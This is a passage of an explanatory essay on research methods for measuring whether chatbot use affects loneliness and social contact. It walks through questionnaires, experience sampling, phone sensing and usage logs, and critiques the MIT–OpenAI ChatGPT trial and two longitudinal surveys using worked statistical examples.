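# Measuring how AI use affects loneliness and social life: questionnaires, experience sampling, phone sensing and usage logs

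## What is being measured, and four ways to measure it

Chatbots are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. People use general assistants such as ChatGPT for work, study and advice, and some also confide in them. Companion chatbots such as Replika exist mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Researchers want to know whether talking to these systems makes people more or less lonely, and whether it reduces the time they spend with other people. Loneliness matters to public health. *Lonely individuals show distinct patterns of social media engagement* (Wang, Aledavood and Kulshrestha, 2025) cites a World Health Organization estimate that about 16% of people worldwide experience loneliness, and studies that link it to depression, cognitive decline and early death.

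Findings on chatbots and loneliness conflict, which may be partly due to how studies measure them. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires in which people look back over days or weeks. Researchers can also prompt people to answer questions during the day, collect data from their phones, or study the records that online services keep. These methods measure different parts of a person's social life, and studies often use one word, such as "loneliness" or "wellbeing", for several things.

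### Loneliness and its neighbours

Loneliness is the felt gap between the social relationships a person has and those they want. Social isolation means having few social contacts, whether or not the person feels lonely. Someone with forty friends can still be lonely if they feel close to none of them.

Time spent with people is a separate quantity, and it is hard to define. Lay, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Misremembering Solitude*, prompted 319 adults in the United Kingdom and Hong Kong five times a day for a week. Participants had nobody nearby at 29.5% of the prompts, were not interacting with anyone in person at 45.1%, and had no contact either in person or online at 26.7%. Any of these could count as "time alone". None of the answer options would have fitted an hour with a chatbot well, since the online ones covered calls, texting and social media. Being alone is also a poor measure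 of loneliness. With nobody around and no contact online, participants rated their loneliness at 2.84 out of 10 on average and their calm at 6.11.

Mood is broader than loneliness, because a tired or irritable person may not feel lonely. Emotional dependence on a chatbot means feeling a need for it and distress when it is unavailable. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week trial with 981 participants, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured dependence with questions about craving adapted from a scale on dependence between people. They measured loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use (compulsive use that does harm) separately. Participants ended the month slightly less lonely on average but also socialising slightly less, a difference that a single score for "social wellbeing" would have hidden.

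The trial measured loneliness with the ULS-8, a short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Respondents rate how often eight statements apply to them. The list in *The neurocognitive impact of loneliness and social networks on social adaptation* includes "I lack companionship", "I feel left out" and "People are around me but not with me". For two of the statements, a higher rating indicates less loneliness, so scorers reverse them. One of these, "I am an outgoing person", seems to describe personality more than loneliness. None of the statements uses the word "lonely", which helps avoid biased answers, according to *Prevalence of loneliness and association with depressive and anxiety symptoms among retirees*. The short form loses little, since its scores correlate at .91 with those from the 20-item original, according to *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Parental Phubbing Scale (PPPS)*.

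On the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale (LSNS-6), respondents count their relatives and friends. One item, as quoted in *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, is "How many relatives do you see or hear from at least once a month?" Two more cover relatives they could call on for help or talk to about private matters, and the same three questions are repeated for friends. Answers range from "none" (0 points) to "nine or more" (5 points), for a total between 0 and 30. A total below 12 indicates isolation, which according to *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation* means fewer than two people, on average, for each kind of contact or support.

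Even this scale does not measure isolation alone. Only the two monthly-contact items count contacts, and the other four concern support, so *Trajectories of loneliness and objective social isolation* used only those two. The scale is also slow to register changes in contact. A person who still hears from six friends every month but sees each of them half as often gets the same score as before. This makes it poorly suited to testing whether chatbots displace time with friends.

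Loneliness can also be a passing state or a stable trait. In *Loneliness as a Predictor of Blunted Heart Rate Variability Responses*, participants rated the same UCLA items for the past 24 hours and for the past five years, and the two sets of scores correlated at only .38. A scale that doesn't state a period probably measures something closer to the trait. Wang and colleagues gave a three-item UCLA scale to the same people every month for half a year. After they adjusted for social media use and demographics, about 70% of the remaining variation was between people rather than within the same person from month to month. A chatbot could change how someone felt on particular evenings and barely affect scores like these.

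### One week, four records

Ruth, an invented user, is 29 and moved to a new city in the spring. On Monday she spends twenty minutes with a chatbot on her work laptop, fixing a spreadsheet. On Wednesday she cancels an evening's climbing with a friend, stays in, and talks to the chatbot on her phone about a break-up from nine until half past ten. She feels calm while she types but lonely at midnight. On Saturday she spends five hours at a party where she knows almost nobody and feels out of place. On Sunday her sister rings and they laugh for fifty minutes. At eight that evening Ruth starts filling in a survey.

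The survey is a **retrospective questionnaire**, a set of questions in which people summarise their feelings or behaviour over a past period. Ruth's contains the ULS-8, the Lubben scale and a question about her hours of AI use. It takes a few minutes and reveals little about her. It gives one loneliness score, probably a mild one, since the phone call is fresh in her mind. Her Lubben score does not change, because she still hears from the climbing friend every month. The form has no separate record of Wednesday midnight, and nobody reading it could tell whether she felt lonely before or after the long chat. She may well forget the spreadsheet when she adds up her hours of AI use.

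**Experience sampling**, also called ecological momentary assessment (EMA), means asking people brief questions about the present moment several times a day. In *Identifying daily-living features related to loneliness*, participants answered "How lonely do you feel right now?" on a scale from 0 to 10, at 8 a.m. and at 2, 5, 8 and 10 p.m. Ruth would answer an hour before Wednesday's chat and again in the middle of it, but researchers would have no answer from her at midnight. They might also have none for Saturday evening if she left her phone in her coat. The method is also demanding, as the 35 prompts that Lay and colleagues sent over a week took about five minutes each, or close to three hours for anyone who answered them all.

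**Passive sensing** uses a phone or wearable to record signals such as location, calls, nearby devices, screen use or typing, without asking the person any questions. In *Low-Burden Digital Phenotyping of Affective Risk*, Henry, Singh and colleagues (2026) combined it with short questionnaires and voice recordings in an app for 120 students. The app logged location about every fifteen minutes when a student was still and about every minute when the student was moving. Ruth's phone would place her at home on Wednesday and at an unfamiliar address for five hours on Saturday, perhaps with dozens of other phones in Bluetooth range. By those signals, Saturday is the most sociable day of her week. Passive sensing takes her almost no effort, but it gives researchers a detailed record of her movements. It can also miss AI use altogether. To protect privacy, Henry and colleagues did not collect data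 on which apps or websites the students opened.

A **log-based measure** uses records that a service or browser keeps of what people did. The chatbot company's servers could hold the full text of Wednesday's conversation, with times. A classifier, a program (often a language model) that sorts messages or conversations into categories, could label it as a talk about a relationship. Outside researchers could get the same text through data donation, in which users export their own records and hand them over. This text is the most intimate material of all, and it concerns the former partner as well as Ruth. Tracking software like that used by Wang and colleagues reveals less, because it stores the app or site, the time and the length of the visit, but not the words. A log that covers only Ruth's phone or her personal account would miss Monday's spreadsheet, and no log contains what she felt after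 she put the phone down. Even time spent takes some guesswork, because a user who pauses between messages may be reading or cooking dinner. Fang and colleagues had to estimate it from the messages.

### How memory reshapes a week

Ruth's Sunday answers depend on more than what happened to her. The classic evidence comes from Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, who showed film clips to 32 students. The students moved a slider to report their feelings second by second, then gave each clip an overall rating. Every clip had a short version and one about three times as long. Length hardly improved the overall ratings of pleasant clips, though it should have if people added up their feelings over time. Those ratings correlated at .77 with the most intense moment, .70 with the final ten seconds and .13 with length. After controlling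 for the peak and the end, the correlation with length fell to .06. Viewers rated the long version of a puppy clip slightly below the short one, although they had enjoyed nearly all of the extra minute.

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled the later studies and found a large and robust peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of duration. Bosch, Ihme and Bohmann (2026), in *Which Moments Matter?*, tested the effect outside the laboratory. They had public transport passengers in three German cities rate their journey every five minutes and again at the end, over 2,576 trips. The worst moment combined with the last one predicted the end-of-trip rating best, clearly better than the average of all the five-minute ratings. Combining the last moment with the classic "peak", the most extreme moment in either direction, predicted it less well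 than the average did. The last five-minute rating came only minutes before the end-of-trip rating and used almost the same wording, which could inflate the match, but the pattern held when the researchers used the second-to-last rating instead.

The rule may apply less well to a week than to a half-hour tram ride. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews its limits, citing a study in three national samples in which the time-weighted average of people's feelings best predicted how they judged a whole day, and endings hardly mattered. The same review reports that somewhere between three and seven weeks after an event, people begin to rely less on remembered detail and more on general knowledge. By then, Ruth's answers may reflect what she believes about herself or about chatbots more than what she remembers.

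The best evidence on how well people recall a single week is from Lay and colleagues, whose participants looked back on their seven days after the prompts had stopped. Participants overestimated how tired they had been but were about right on their overall loneliness, which is encouraging for weekly questionnaires. However, they overestimated how lonely they had felt while alone, and did so more if they tended to be alone for reasons such as shyness or rejection. Since people often talk to chatbots when they are alone, they may also overestimate how lonely they felt "while using it".

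Current mood also affects people's answers. Schwarz and Clore (1983), in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, put 61 undergraduates in a good or bad mood by having them describe a happy or sad event, and proposed that people treat their current mood as information about their lives as a whole. One well-known finding cited in support was that people report more satisfaction in fine weather. The researchers who write the methods blog Data Colada later concluded that the data overwhelmingly contradict this finding, though they did not think this refuted the theory. Lay and colleagues also found a mood effect. For each extra point of loneliness or tiredness that participants felt while filling in the final survey, on a scale of 0 to 10, they overestimated the week's level by about another quarter of a point.

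If people exaggerate by the same amount each time, the error cancels out when researchers subtract a "before" score from an "after" score. But subtraction doesn't remove the effect of a mood the chatbot has just produced, so people surveyed straight after a pleasant half-hour session may rate their whole week too highly. Remembered feelings are still worth measuring for their own sake, since Ruth will decide whether to go to the next party based on how she remembers the last one.

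### Bias, comparison and cause

Validity is how well a measure captures what researchers want to measure. Counting phones in Bluetooth range may be a valid measure of how crowded Ruth's Saturday was, but it is a poor measure of companionship.

Reactivity is a change in behaviour or feeling caused by being measured. The app that Henry and colleagues used showed students charts of their moods and sent supportive messages when their answers shifted, so it could have altered the feelings it was tracking. A demand effect is a shift in answers or behaviour towards what participants think the researchers expect. This is a particular worry when participants can easily guess the study's purpose, as in a trial of a companion chatbot.

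A within-person effect is how a person's outcome differs between times when they use AI more and times when they use it less. A between-person effect is how people who use AI more, on average, differ from people who use it less. To separate them, researchers split each day's use into the person's own average and that day's distance from it:

use on a day = personal average + (use on that day − personal average)

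Ruth's 110 minutes average about 16 a day, so her 90 minutes on Wednesday were about 74 above her average. The two effects can differ. Henry and colleagues had students pick emojis each day to show how they felt. Students who chose more positive emojis on average had clearly lower depression scores. A student's scores also tended to be lower in periods when they chose more positive emojis than usual, but that effect was less than half the size and was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

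AI use is the exposure in these studies and wellbeing is the outcome, and each needs its own good measure. Logs suit the exposure because people are often far off when they estimate their own screen time. Loneliness is a feeling, so researchers have to ask people about it. Random error in measuring the exposure makes real links look weaker. If half the variation in reported use is noise, a true correlation of .20 shows up as about .14. Error shared by both measures can create a link where none exists. If Ruth reports her hours and her loneliness on the same form while in a low mood, the mood may push both answers up. Pairing logs with questionnaires removes that risk. Wang and colleagues did this for social media and found that people whose logs showed more time on it reported more loneliness.

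Even good measures of both do not show that one causes the other. Wang and colleagues write that social media use "drives the effect", but their design cannot establish this, since lonely people may turn to social media more. Within-person comparisons rule out stable differences between people, such as personality, but not things that change from day to day. Ruth's break-up, for example, could explain the cancelled climbing, the long chat and the bad midnight.

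Random assignment rules out such hidden causes only for the things researchers assign. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, so differences between those groups support a causal interpretation. But participants chose how long to talk beyond a required five minutes a day, so the finding that heavier users ended up lonelier is a correlation, no matter how exactly their minutes were recorded. Everyone in the trial also used a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the overall changes over the month. A better loneliness scale would not have solved that problem, which called for a comparison group without a chatbot.

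## The MIT and OpenAI trial: weekly questionnaires over four weeks

The best-known experiment on chatbots and loneliness is a four-week trial of ChatGPT by Fang and colleagues. It used questionnaires to measure how people felt and logs to measure how much they used the chatbot. Seven of the eleven researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab and the other four at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI also ran a companion analysis of ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

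The researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to one of three ways of using ChatGPT: typing, speaking with a version that had a neutral voice, or speaking with one that had a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned what people talked about. Some could choose any subject, while others received a daily prompt that was either personal (about their own memories, for instance) or impersonal (about history, say). This made nine combinations of mode and topic, with about 109 people in each.

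The researchers told all participants to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and gave them weekly questionnaires on four outcomes. The loneliness score was the average of the eight ULS-8 answers and ran from 1 (least lonely) to 4. The researchers measured socialising with the Lubben scale, on which a person's score hardly changes if they see the same friends less often. The other two questionnaires covered emotional dependence and problematic use.

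According to the logs, participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the required minimum, or about two and a half hours over the four weeks. Individual averages ranged from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes a day, so Ruth, at 16 minutes, would have been one of the heavier users. Because nobody averaged even half an hour a day, we can learn little from the results about people who spend hours a day with a companion chatbot.

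Participants gave up a good deal of privacy. The researchers held more than 300,000 messages, about eleven per person per day, alongside weekly scores for loneliness and dependence, and a third of the participants had been told to talk about personal matters. The weekly questions may also have affected the results. Someone who has to report every week whether they crave the chatbot may start to watch their use, or guess what the researchers are worried about. That would affect all nine groups about equally, so it would distort the average change over the month more than the comparisons between groups.

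### What changed between March and October 2025

In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that people with a voice chatbot appeared less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. They also reported that personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness and somewhat less dependence than open-ended ones. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence.

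These are no longer the trial's reported findings. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) revised *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* that October and reported that they had detected no significant effects of the experimental conditions.

The March and October versions use the same data but different main statistical models. In March, the researchers adjusted for how long each person had used the chatbot when they compared the groups. The main model in the October version adjusts only for each person's starting score, age and gender.

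Adjusting for use time, which compares people who used the chatbot equally, can mislead because people build up their minutes after the assignment, and the assignment can affect how many they use. Suppose that neither voice nor text affects loneliness, and that each group has 300 people. In both groups, 100 people have a bad month and their loneliness rises by 0.4 points, 100 have an ordinary month and their loneliness stays the same, and 100 have a good month and their loneliness falls by 0.4 points. Suppose also that voice is more fun to use. In the text group, only the people having a bad month use the chatbot for ten minutes a day, and the rest use it for five. In the voice group, the people having an ordinary month also use it for ten minutes.

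| | Text: average change in loneliness | Voice: average change in loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute users | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Five-minute users | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 |

Voice looks better by 0.2 points among both heavy and light users, even though it had no effect. The adjustment created the difference by comparing different kinds of people. It is hard to know whether this produced the March results, but the possibility is a good reason to prefer the October model.

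The October model compares how people ended the month after researchers assigned them voice or text, so it includes the effects of any extra use that voice encouraged. A company deciding whether to release a voice feature needs to know this total effect, because an estimate that holds minutes fixed would leave out any harm from people using the chatbot for longer.

On this comparison, neither mode nor conversation type had a significant effect on loneliness or socialising. People in the personal-conversation group had somewhat lower dependence and problematic use, but those differences were not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The trial compared both voice modes with text, and both prompted conversation types with open-ended ones, on four outcomes, which makes 16 tests. Without the correction, if nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, there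 would be a 56% chance that at least one was significant at the usual 5% level.

Fang and colleagues found that both the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across conditions. So the lack of detectable effects on wellbeing does not seem to be due to the nine groups having had the same experience.

### Assigned modes, chosen minutes

Only correlations remained in the October version. Participants who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes regardless of condition, and those who trusted it more or felt more socially attracted to it had higher dependence and problematic use.

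Heavy use may do harm, but the first of these can't show that it does, because participants chose how many minutes they spent with the chatbot. Although the trial was an experiment, its evidence on the amount of use is observational. People often take it as evidence of harm anyway. The MIT Media Lab headline *Study finds extensive AI chatbot use can deepen feelings of loneliness*, for example, reads as cause and effect.

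Suppose Ruth had joined with a loneliness score of 2.2 and gone through her break-up in the second week. She starts talking to the chatbot for twenty minutes a day and finishes the month at 2.6. Another participant also starts at 2.2, has an uneventful month, uses the chatbot for five minutes a day and finishes at 2.2. The heavier user got lonelier, but the data would be the same whether the chatbot made Ruth lonelier, had no effect, or kept her score from rising even higher, say to 2.8.

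Adjusting for starting loneliness doesn't help, because the two people started at the same level. It also doesn't remove all the initial differences between people, because a questionnaire measures loneliness imprecisely. If two people both score 2.2 on the first day, one may usually be lonelier but have answered on a good afternoon. She is likely to score higher next time. If lonelier people also use the chatbot more, heavy use will seem to predict a rise in loneliness when scores like hers are only returning to their usual level.

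Questionnaires on problematic use typically include items such as failing to cut down, so people who spend more time with a chatbot tend to score higher almost by definition. The correlation between time spent and problematic use is therefore weaker evidence of harm than the correlation between time spent and loneliness.

Researchers could test the effect of heavy use by asking half the participants to use AI for 5 minutes a day and the other half for 30. Many in the second group would fall short. Suppose the groups averaged 5 and 20 minutes, and the second ended the month 0.06 points lonelier. The fair comparison includes everyone in each group, even those who ignored the request. Dividing the 0.06 points by the 15 extra minutes gives 0.004 points per daily minute. This estimate is valid only if the request affected loneliness entirely through time spent using AI, which would not hold if,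 say, resentment of the chore also affected how lonely people felt.

Assigning people to use chatbots more raises an ethical problem if the extra use might harm them. A trial that recruited heavy users and asked a random half to cut down would be easier to defend. It would also study the people of most concern. The MIT and OpenAI trial included few of them, since its participants averaged five minutes of use a day.

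### The missing comparison group

Average loneliness among the 981 participants fell from 2.22 at the start of the trial to 2.16 at the end. The fall is roughly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But everyone used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one, and something else may have caused the fall.

Besides the season, taking part in a study could have lowered loneliness, as could answering the questionnaire again, since people often report fewer bad feelings in later rounds. The data fit equally well with the chatbot raising loneliness by 0.10, if these influences alone would have lowered the average by 0.16, or lowering it by 0.10, if they would have raised the average by 0.04.

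The trial had no group without a chatbot, which also limits what its null results mean. If typing and talking leave people equally lonely, both may be harmless, or both may do the same amount of harm. A company could conclude that its voice feature seems no worse than its text product, but not that either is safe.

The group assigned impersonal conversations partly substitutes for a control group. These participants answered the same questionnaires at the same time of year and also had a daily task, so comparing them with the personal group isolates the effect of talking about personal matters. But they still spent five minutes a day with a friendly, fluent chatbot, so the comparison would miss any effect of that contact that doesn't depend on the subject. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a trial with 183 people, did include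 a control group and found no overall effect on loneliness or social health.

### How small a difference could the trial detect?

"No significant effect" could mean that the modes really have the same effect or that the trial was too small to tell them apart. The published figures are enough for a rough calculation of the smallest difference in loneliness between two modes that the trial had a good chance of detecting:

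smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × SD × √(1 − r²) × √(2 / n)

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much loneliness scores vary between people, and was 0.77 at the start. n is the number of people in each mode, about 327. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power, which means the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

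The remaining term, r, is the correlation between people's scores at the start and at the end. It matters because the model adjusts for starting scores, and so removes the variation they can predict. In the October version, each extra point of loneliness at the start went with 0.86 extra points at the end (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 0.90). Multiplying that slope by the ratio of the two standard deviations, 0.77 / 0.79, gives a correlation of about 0.84. The calculation is then:

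2.80 × 0.77 × √(1 − 0.84²) × √(2 / 327) ≈ 0.09 points

A slightly higher correlation of 0.88 would bring it down to 0.08. Other choices make more difference:

| Comparison | People per group | Correlation | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two modes | 327 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Two modes | 327 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Two modes, with a threshold strict enough for 16 tests | 327 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
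| Two of the nine combinations | 109 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Two modes, ignoring starting scores | 327 | 0 | 0.17 |

The formula assumes that the groups are the same size and have the same spread of scores, that first and last scores have a straight-line relationship, and that mode did not affect who dropped out. It also treats the slope as if the model had left out age and gender, which should make little difference. Because of these approximations, the second decimal place of the result is not reliable.

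A difference of 0.09 is small, at about 0.12 standard deviations, and well below what most people would notice in themselves. It is about what would result if three in four people changed only one of their eight questionnaire answers by one step. So the trial is fairly good evidence against a large difference in loneliness between people who type to a chatbot and people who talk to it, when they use it for about five minutes a day for a month.

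The trial is much weaker evidence against a difference as small as 0.06 points, the average fall in loneliness over the month. If voice had lowered loneliness by that much and text had not changed it, the trial would have had only about an even chance of detecting the difference. Differences between specific combinations of chatbot mode and conversation type are even harder to detect. If people assigned personal conversations had ended up 0.1 points lonelier with the engaging voice than with text, the researchers would probably have missed it. Small average effects can also matter when a product has hundreds of millions of users, particularly if they come from large effects on a few people.

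### Can a stable scale register a month's change?

People's scores were stable enough that, without adjusting for starting scores, the researchers would have needed more than three times as many participants to detect the same 0.09-point difference.

The same stability may mean that the scale responds slowly. The correlation can't settle this, because it mainly reflects whether people keep their places relative to one another, and it would not change if everyone's loneliness fell by half a point. The scale's content is some cause for concern, though, because nobody is likely to change their answer to "I am an outgoing person" after two and a half hours with a chatbot. If only five of the eight answers can realistically change in a month, those five must each shift by about 0.15 points to move the average by 0.09. People who fill in the same form every week may also remember their last answers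 and repeat them.

The calculation gives the smallest detectable difference in questionnaire scores. The smallest detectable difference in the loneliness people actually experience could be several times larger. Suppose a chatbot made people's evenings lonelier by 0.3 points, on a question with the same range as the ULS-8, and a quarter of that increase showed up in their ULS-8 scores. The scores would rise by 0.075, and the trial would have a better than even chance of detecting that only if the researchers ran a single test with no correction.

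Self-reported loneliness can change within four weeks. Fortune (2026) reported on a 28-day experiment with 12,365 French adults in which loneliness rose among those assigned to hold personal conversations with a chatbot, while the others went about their normal days. That trial had around 19 times as many people per group as the MIT and OpenAI trial, so on the assumptions above it could detect differences about a quarter as large.

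The choice of questions may matter as much as the number of participants. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and found that increased chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader and more stable measure of social connection. A single question is noisier, and one positive result out of two is weak evidence. Still, the MIT and OpenAI trial could have added a daily question about how lonely participants felt at that moment, since they were already opening a chatbot every day and answering would have taken only a few seconds.

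## Two surveys that followed users over months

A four-week trial cannot reveal effects that take longer to build up, and it would be difficult to make people stick to an assigned amount of chatbot use for a year. Surveys can run that long because researchers let people use chatbots as they like and question them again later. Two surveys reported in 2026 took this approach. One followed adults in general, and the other followed users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, romantic partners and other personas.

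### Four waves in a year

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Of the 2,149 people who completed at least one survey, only 979 completed all four, according to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026).

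Participants reported how often over the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, including advice on life decisions, regular conversation and companionship. At each wave, 26% to 30% reported such use. Participants also rated how emotionally isolated they had felt from other people over the same period, and completed a broader measure of social connection. Four months is a long time to recall, so many answers probably reflect general beliefs more than memories. But the study intruded little on participants' privacy, since it relied on their own reports of chatbot use and not on their conversations.

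### How a cross-lagged model works

If lonely people use chatbots more, a single survey cannot show which came first. With several waves, researchers can fit a cross-lagged model, which is a pair of equations:

later isolation = a × earlier isolation + b × earlier chatbot use

later chatbot use = c × earlier chatbot use + d × earlier isolation

The terms a and c measure how much isolation and chatbot use persist over time. Because the first equation accounts for earlier isolation, b shows whether heavier users ended up more isolated than their earlier isolation would predict. Similarly, d shows whether more isolated people went on to use chatbots more than their earlier use would predict.

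In this simple form, b can be positive for two reasons. People may become more isolated after using chatbots more, or people who are usually isolated may also usually use chatbots more. A newer version, the random-intercept cross-lagged model, estimates each person's usual levels and analyses only departures from them, to isolate the within-person effect. *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* explains that this adjusts for stable differences between people, including unmeasured ones, as long as their influence is constant.

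Suppose Ruth rates her chatbot use at 1, 5, 2 and 2 over four waves, and her isolation at 3, 3, 5 and 3. Her use rises above its usual level at the second wave and her isolation does the same at the third, which counts towards a positive b. A neighbour who scores 5 on both every time contributes nothing to b. This version needs at least three waves. It can still mislead when some other influence changes over time, according to *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression*.

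Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that increased use tended to come before increased isolation. Folk said in 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* that both effects were small and about the same size. Under one proposed benchmark, cross-lagged coefficients of .03 are small, .07 medium and .12 large. At .03, someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation higher would later score 0.03 standard deviations higher on isolation, too little for anyone to notice in themselves.

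Folk also cautioned against calling this a spiral, because other changes in people's lives, such as Ruth's break-up, could be increasing both chatbot use and loneliness. The researchers asked about break-ups, moves and other major events, and Hedrih reports that these did not predict more chatbot use at the next wave. That makes such events a less likely explanation, though a break-up could still increase someone's use for a few weeks, with the effect gone by the next survey four months later. Gradual changes, such as worsening depression or a fading friendship, are harder to rule out.

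Dormann and Griffin (2015), in *Optimal Time Lags in Panel Studies*, also point out that cross-lagged coefficients can vary with the time between waves. If a chatbot raised someone's isolation by 0.4 points and the increase halved every month, only 0.025 points would remain after four months. A survey with waves four months apart would almost certainly not detect the increase.

### One question against a broad scale

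Chatbot use was linked to later loneliness on the single question, but the link was not significant on the broader measure of social connection. A company that had studied its product with only one of these measures could have reached either conclusion, depending on which it chose.

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that feelings of isolation come and go, while social connection is closer to a stable self-image that chatbots are unlikely to change. Research on other loneliness measures supports the idea that single questions pick up more change than longer scales. *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?* (Mund, Maes and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis in which passing states accounted for about half of the variation in single-question scores but about a quarter in scores on a six-item scale.

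Those figures allow a rough estimate of how much sensitivity might matter. Suppose chatbot use affects only the passing part of loneliness, and raises it by 0.1 of its own standard deviation. The single question would then rise by 0.1 × √0.5, or about 0.07 standard deviations, and the scale by 0.1 × √0.25, or 0.05. The scale would still show the effect, but at about 70% of the size shown by the single question.

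A difference of that size could easily make one result significant and the other not. If the coefficients were .050 and .035, each with a standard error of .02, the first would be 2.5 standard errors from zero and the second only 1.75, below the usual significance cutoff of 1.96. Yet the gap between the two coefficients would be well within the margin of error. Researchers have to test the difference between the coefficients to show that the measures behave differently.

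There may also be no effect on either measure, in which case even two independent tests would give at least one false positive about 10% of the time. Folk and Dunn described their analyses as exploratory and urged caution.

Random error is a less obvious suspect. Mund and colleagues estimated the reliability of three single questions, meaning the share of variation that is not random error, at between .71 and .82. This is respectable, but the model adjusts for earlier isolation, so it has the same weakness as the MIT and OpenAI trial: noise in the earlier score can make heavier use seem to predict a rise. Suppose people's true isolation never changes and correlates at r with their chatbot use, which has no effect on it. If the isolation measure has reliability R and use is measured perfectly, the simple model gives:

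b = r√R × (1 − R) / (1 − r²R)

When r is .20, b is about .045 for a measure with a reliability of .75 and about .02 for one with a reliability of .90. The noisier measure produces a false effect that is more than twice as large and exceeds the benchmark for a small effect. The random-intercept version would remove this false effect, because in this example everyone's true isolation stays at its usual level.

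The two measures may also capture different things. *Screening for loneliness in representative population samples* found a correlation of only .57 between a single loneliness question and a three-item scale. If each had a reliability of .75, correcting for random error would raise the correlation to .57 / .75, or .76. The underlying feelings would then overlap substantially but could still change separately. For example, long evenings with a chatbot could make Ruth feel cut off from people without changing how many she could call on.

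The most likely explanation is a small effect that shows up more weakly in the broader measure, but the result could well be due to chance. A repeat of the survey would be more convincing if the researchers named the single question as their main outcome in advance.

### Do companion users spend less time with people?

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a possible mechanism called social displacement, in which time with chatbots replaces time with people. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users in the United States, and 439 of them again about a year later. The lab's earlier study of Character.AI, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), had linked seeking emotional support from AI companions to lower wellbeing among people with limited social networks.

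Losing 63% of the participants could bias the results, because those who returned had started with lower wellbeing and less intense chatbot use than those who dropped out. The researchers adjusted for this, but they could not fully adjust for differences they did not measure. Of those who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and the main analysis counted their use as zero.

The researchers measured wellbeing with six statements about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support. They also measured the intensity of chatbot use, its use for companionship, and how freely people disclosed personal matters. At the follow-up, they added one question about how much time per day participants had spent with other people in person over the past week.

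Intensity of use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later, once the model accounted for earlier wellbeing and current use. Current use did. People who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively at follow-up reported 0.17 standard deviations less in-person time. Each standard deviation of in-person time, in turn, went with 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the estimated path from use to wellbeing through contact:

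−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.024

This is tiny, at roughly 0.03 points on the seven-point wellbeing scale. Zhang and colleagues' coefficients suggest that lower in-person interaction accounted for only about 28% of the link between use and wellbeing, leaving a direct link of −0.06, although they write that it "mainly" explained the link. The shares for companionship and self-disclosure are similar, at around 30%. The direct links were not statistically significant in the full sample, but among people still using chatbots, the direct link for intensity was −0.11 and significant.

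A bigger problem is that displacement means a fall in contact, and researchers cannot detect a fall from one measurement. Someone who spends hours with chatbots and little time with people may have had just as little company before first using Character.AI. The study lasted a year, but its evidence that use reduces contact is a correlation between answers given in the same survey. The model adjusted this correlation for age, gender, relationship status, length of chatbot use and the likelihood of returning, but not for earlier contact.

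### When every answer comes from the same person

Shared-method bias is a link between two measures that comes from how researchers collected them. For example, a low mood can affect all of Ruth's answers on the same form. The Character.AI users reported their chatbot use, social contact and wellbeing on a single form.

Overlapping questions can have a similar effect. Three of the six wellbeing statements concern loneliness, belonging or support, so people with more company tend to score higher almost by definition. The intensity scale covers time and also feelings, such as feeling out of touch after not talking to chatbots for a while. Bias can also hide a link between time with chatbots and time with people. Both questions had the same six answer options, so anyone who tends to pick high options would appear to have plenty of both.

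A rough calculation shows how much a passing mood might explain. If nothing else connects two answers, the correlation that mood creates between them is:

size of correlation = √(share of first answer due to mood × share of second answer due to mood)

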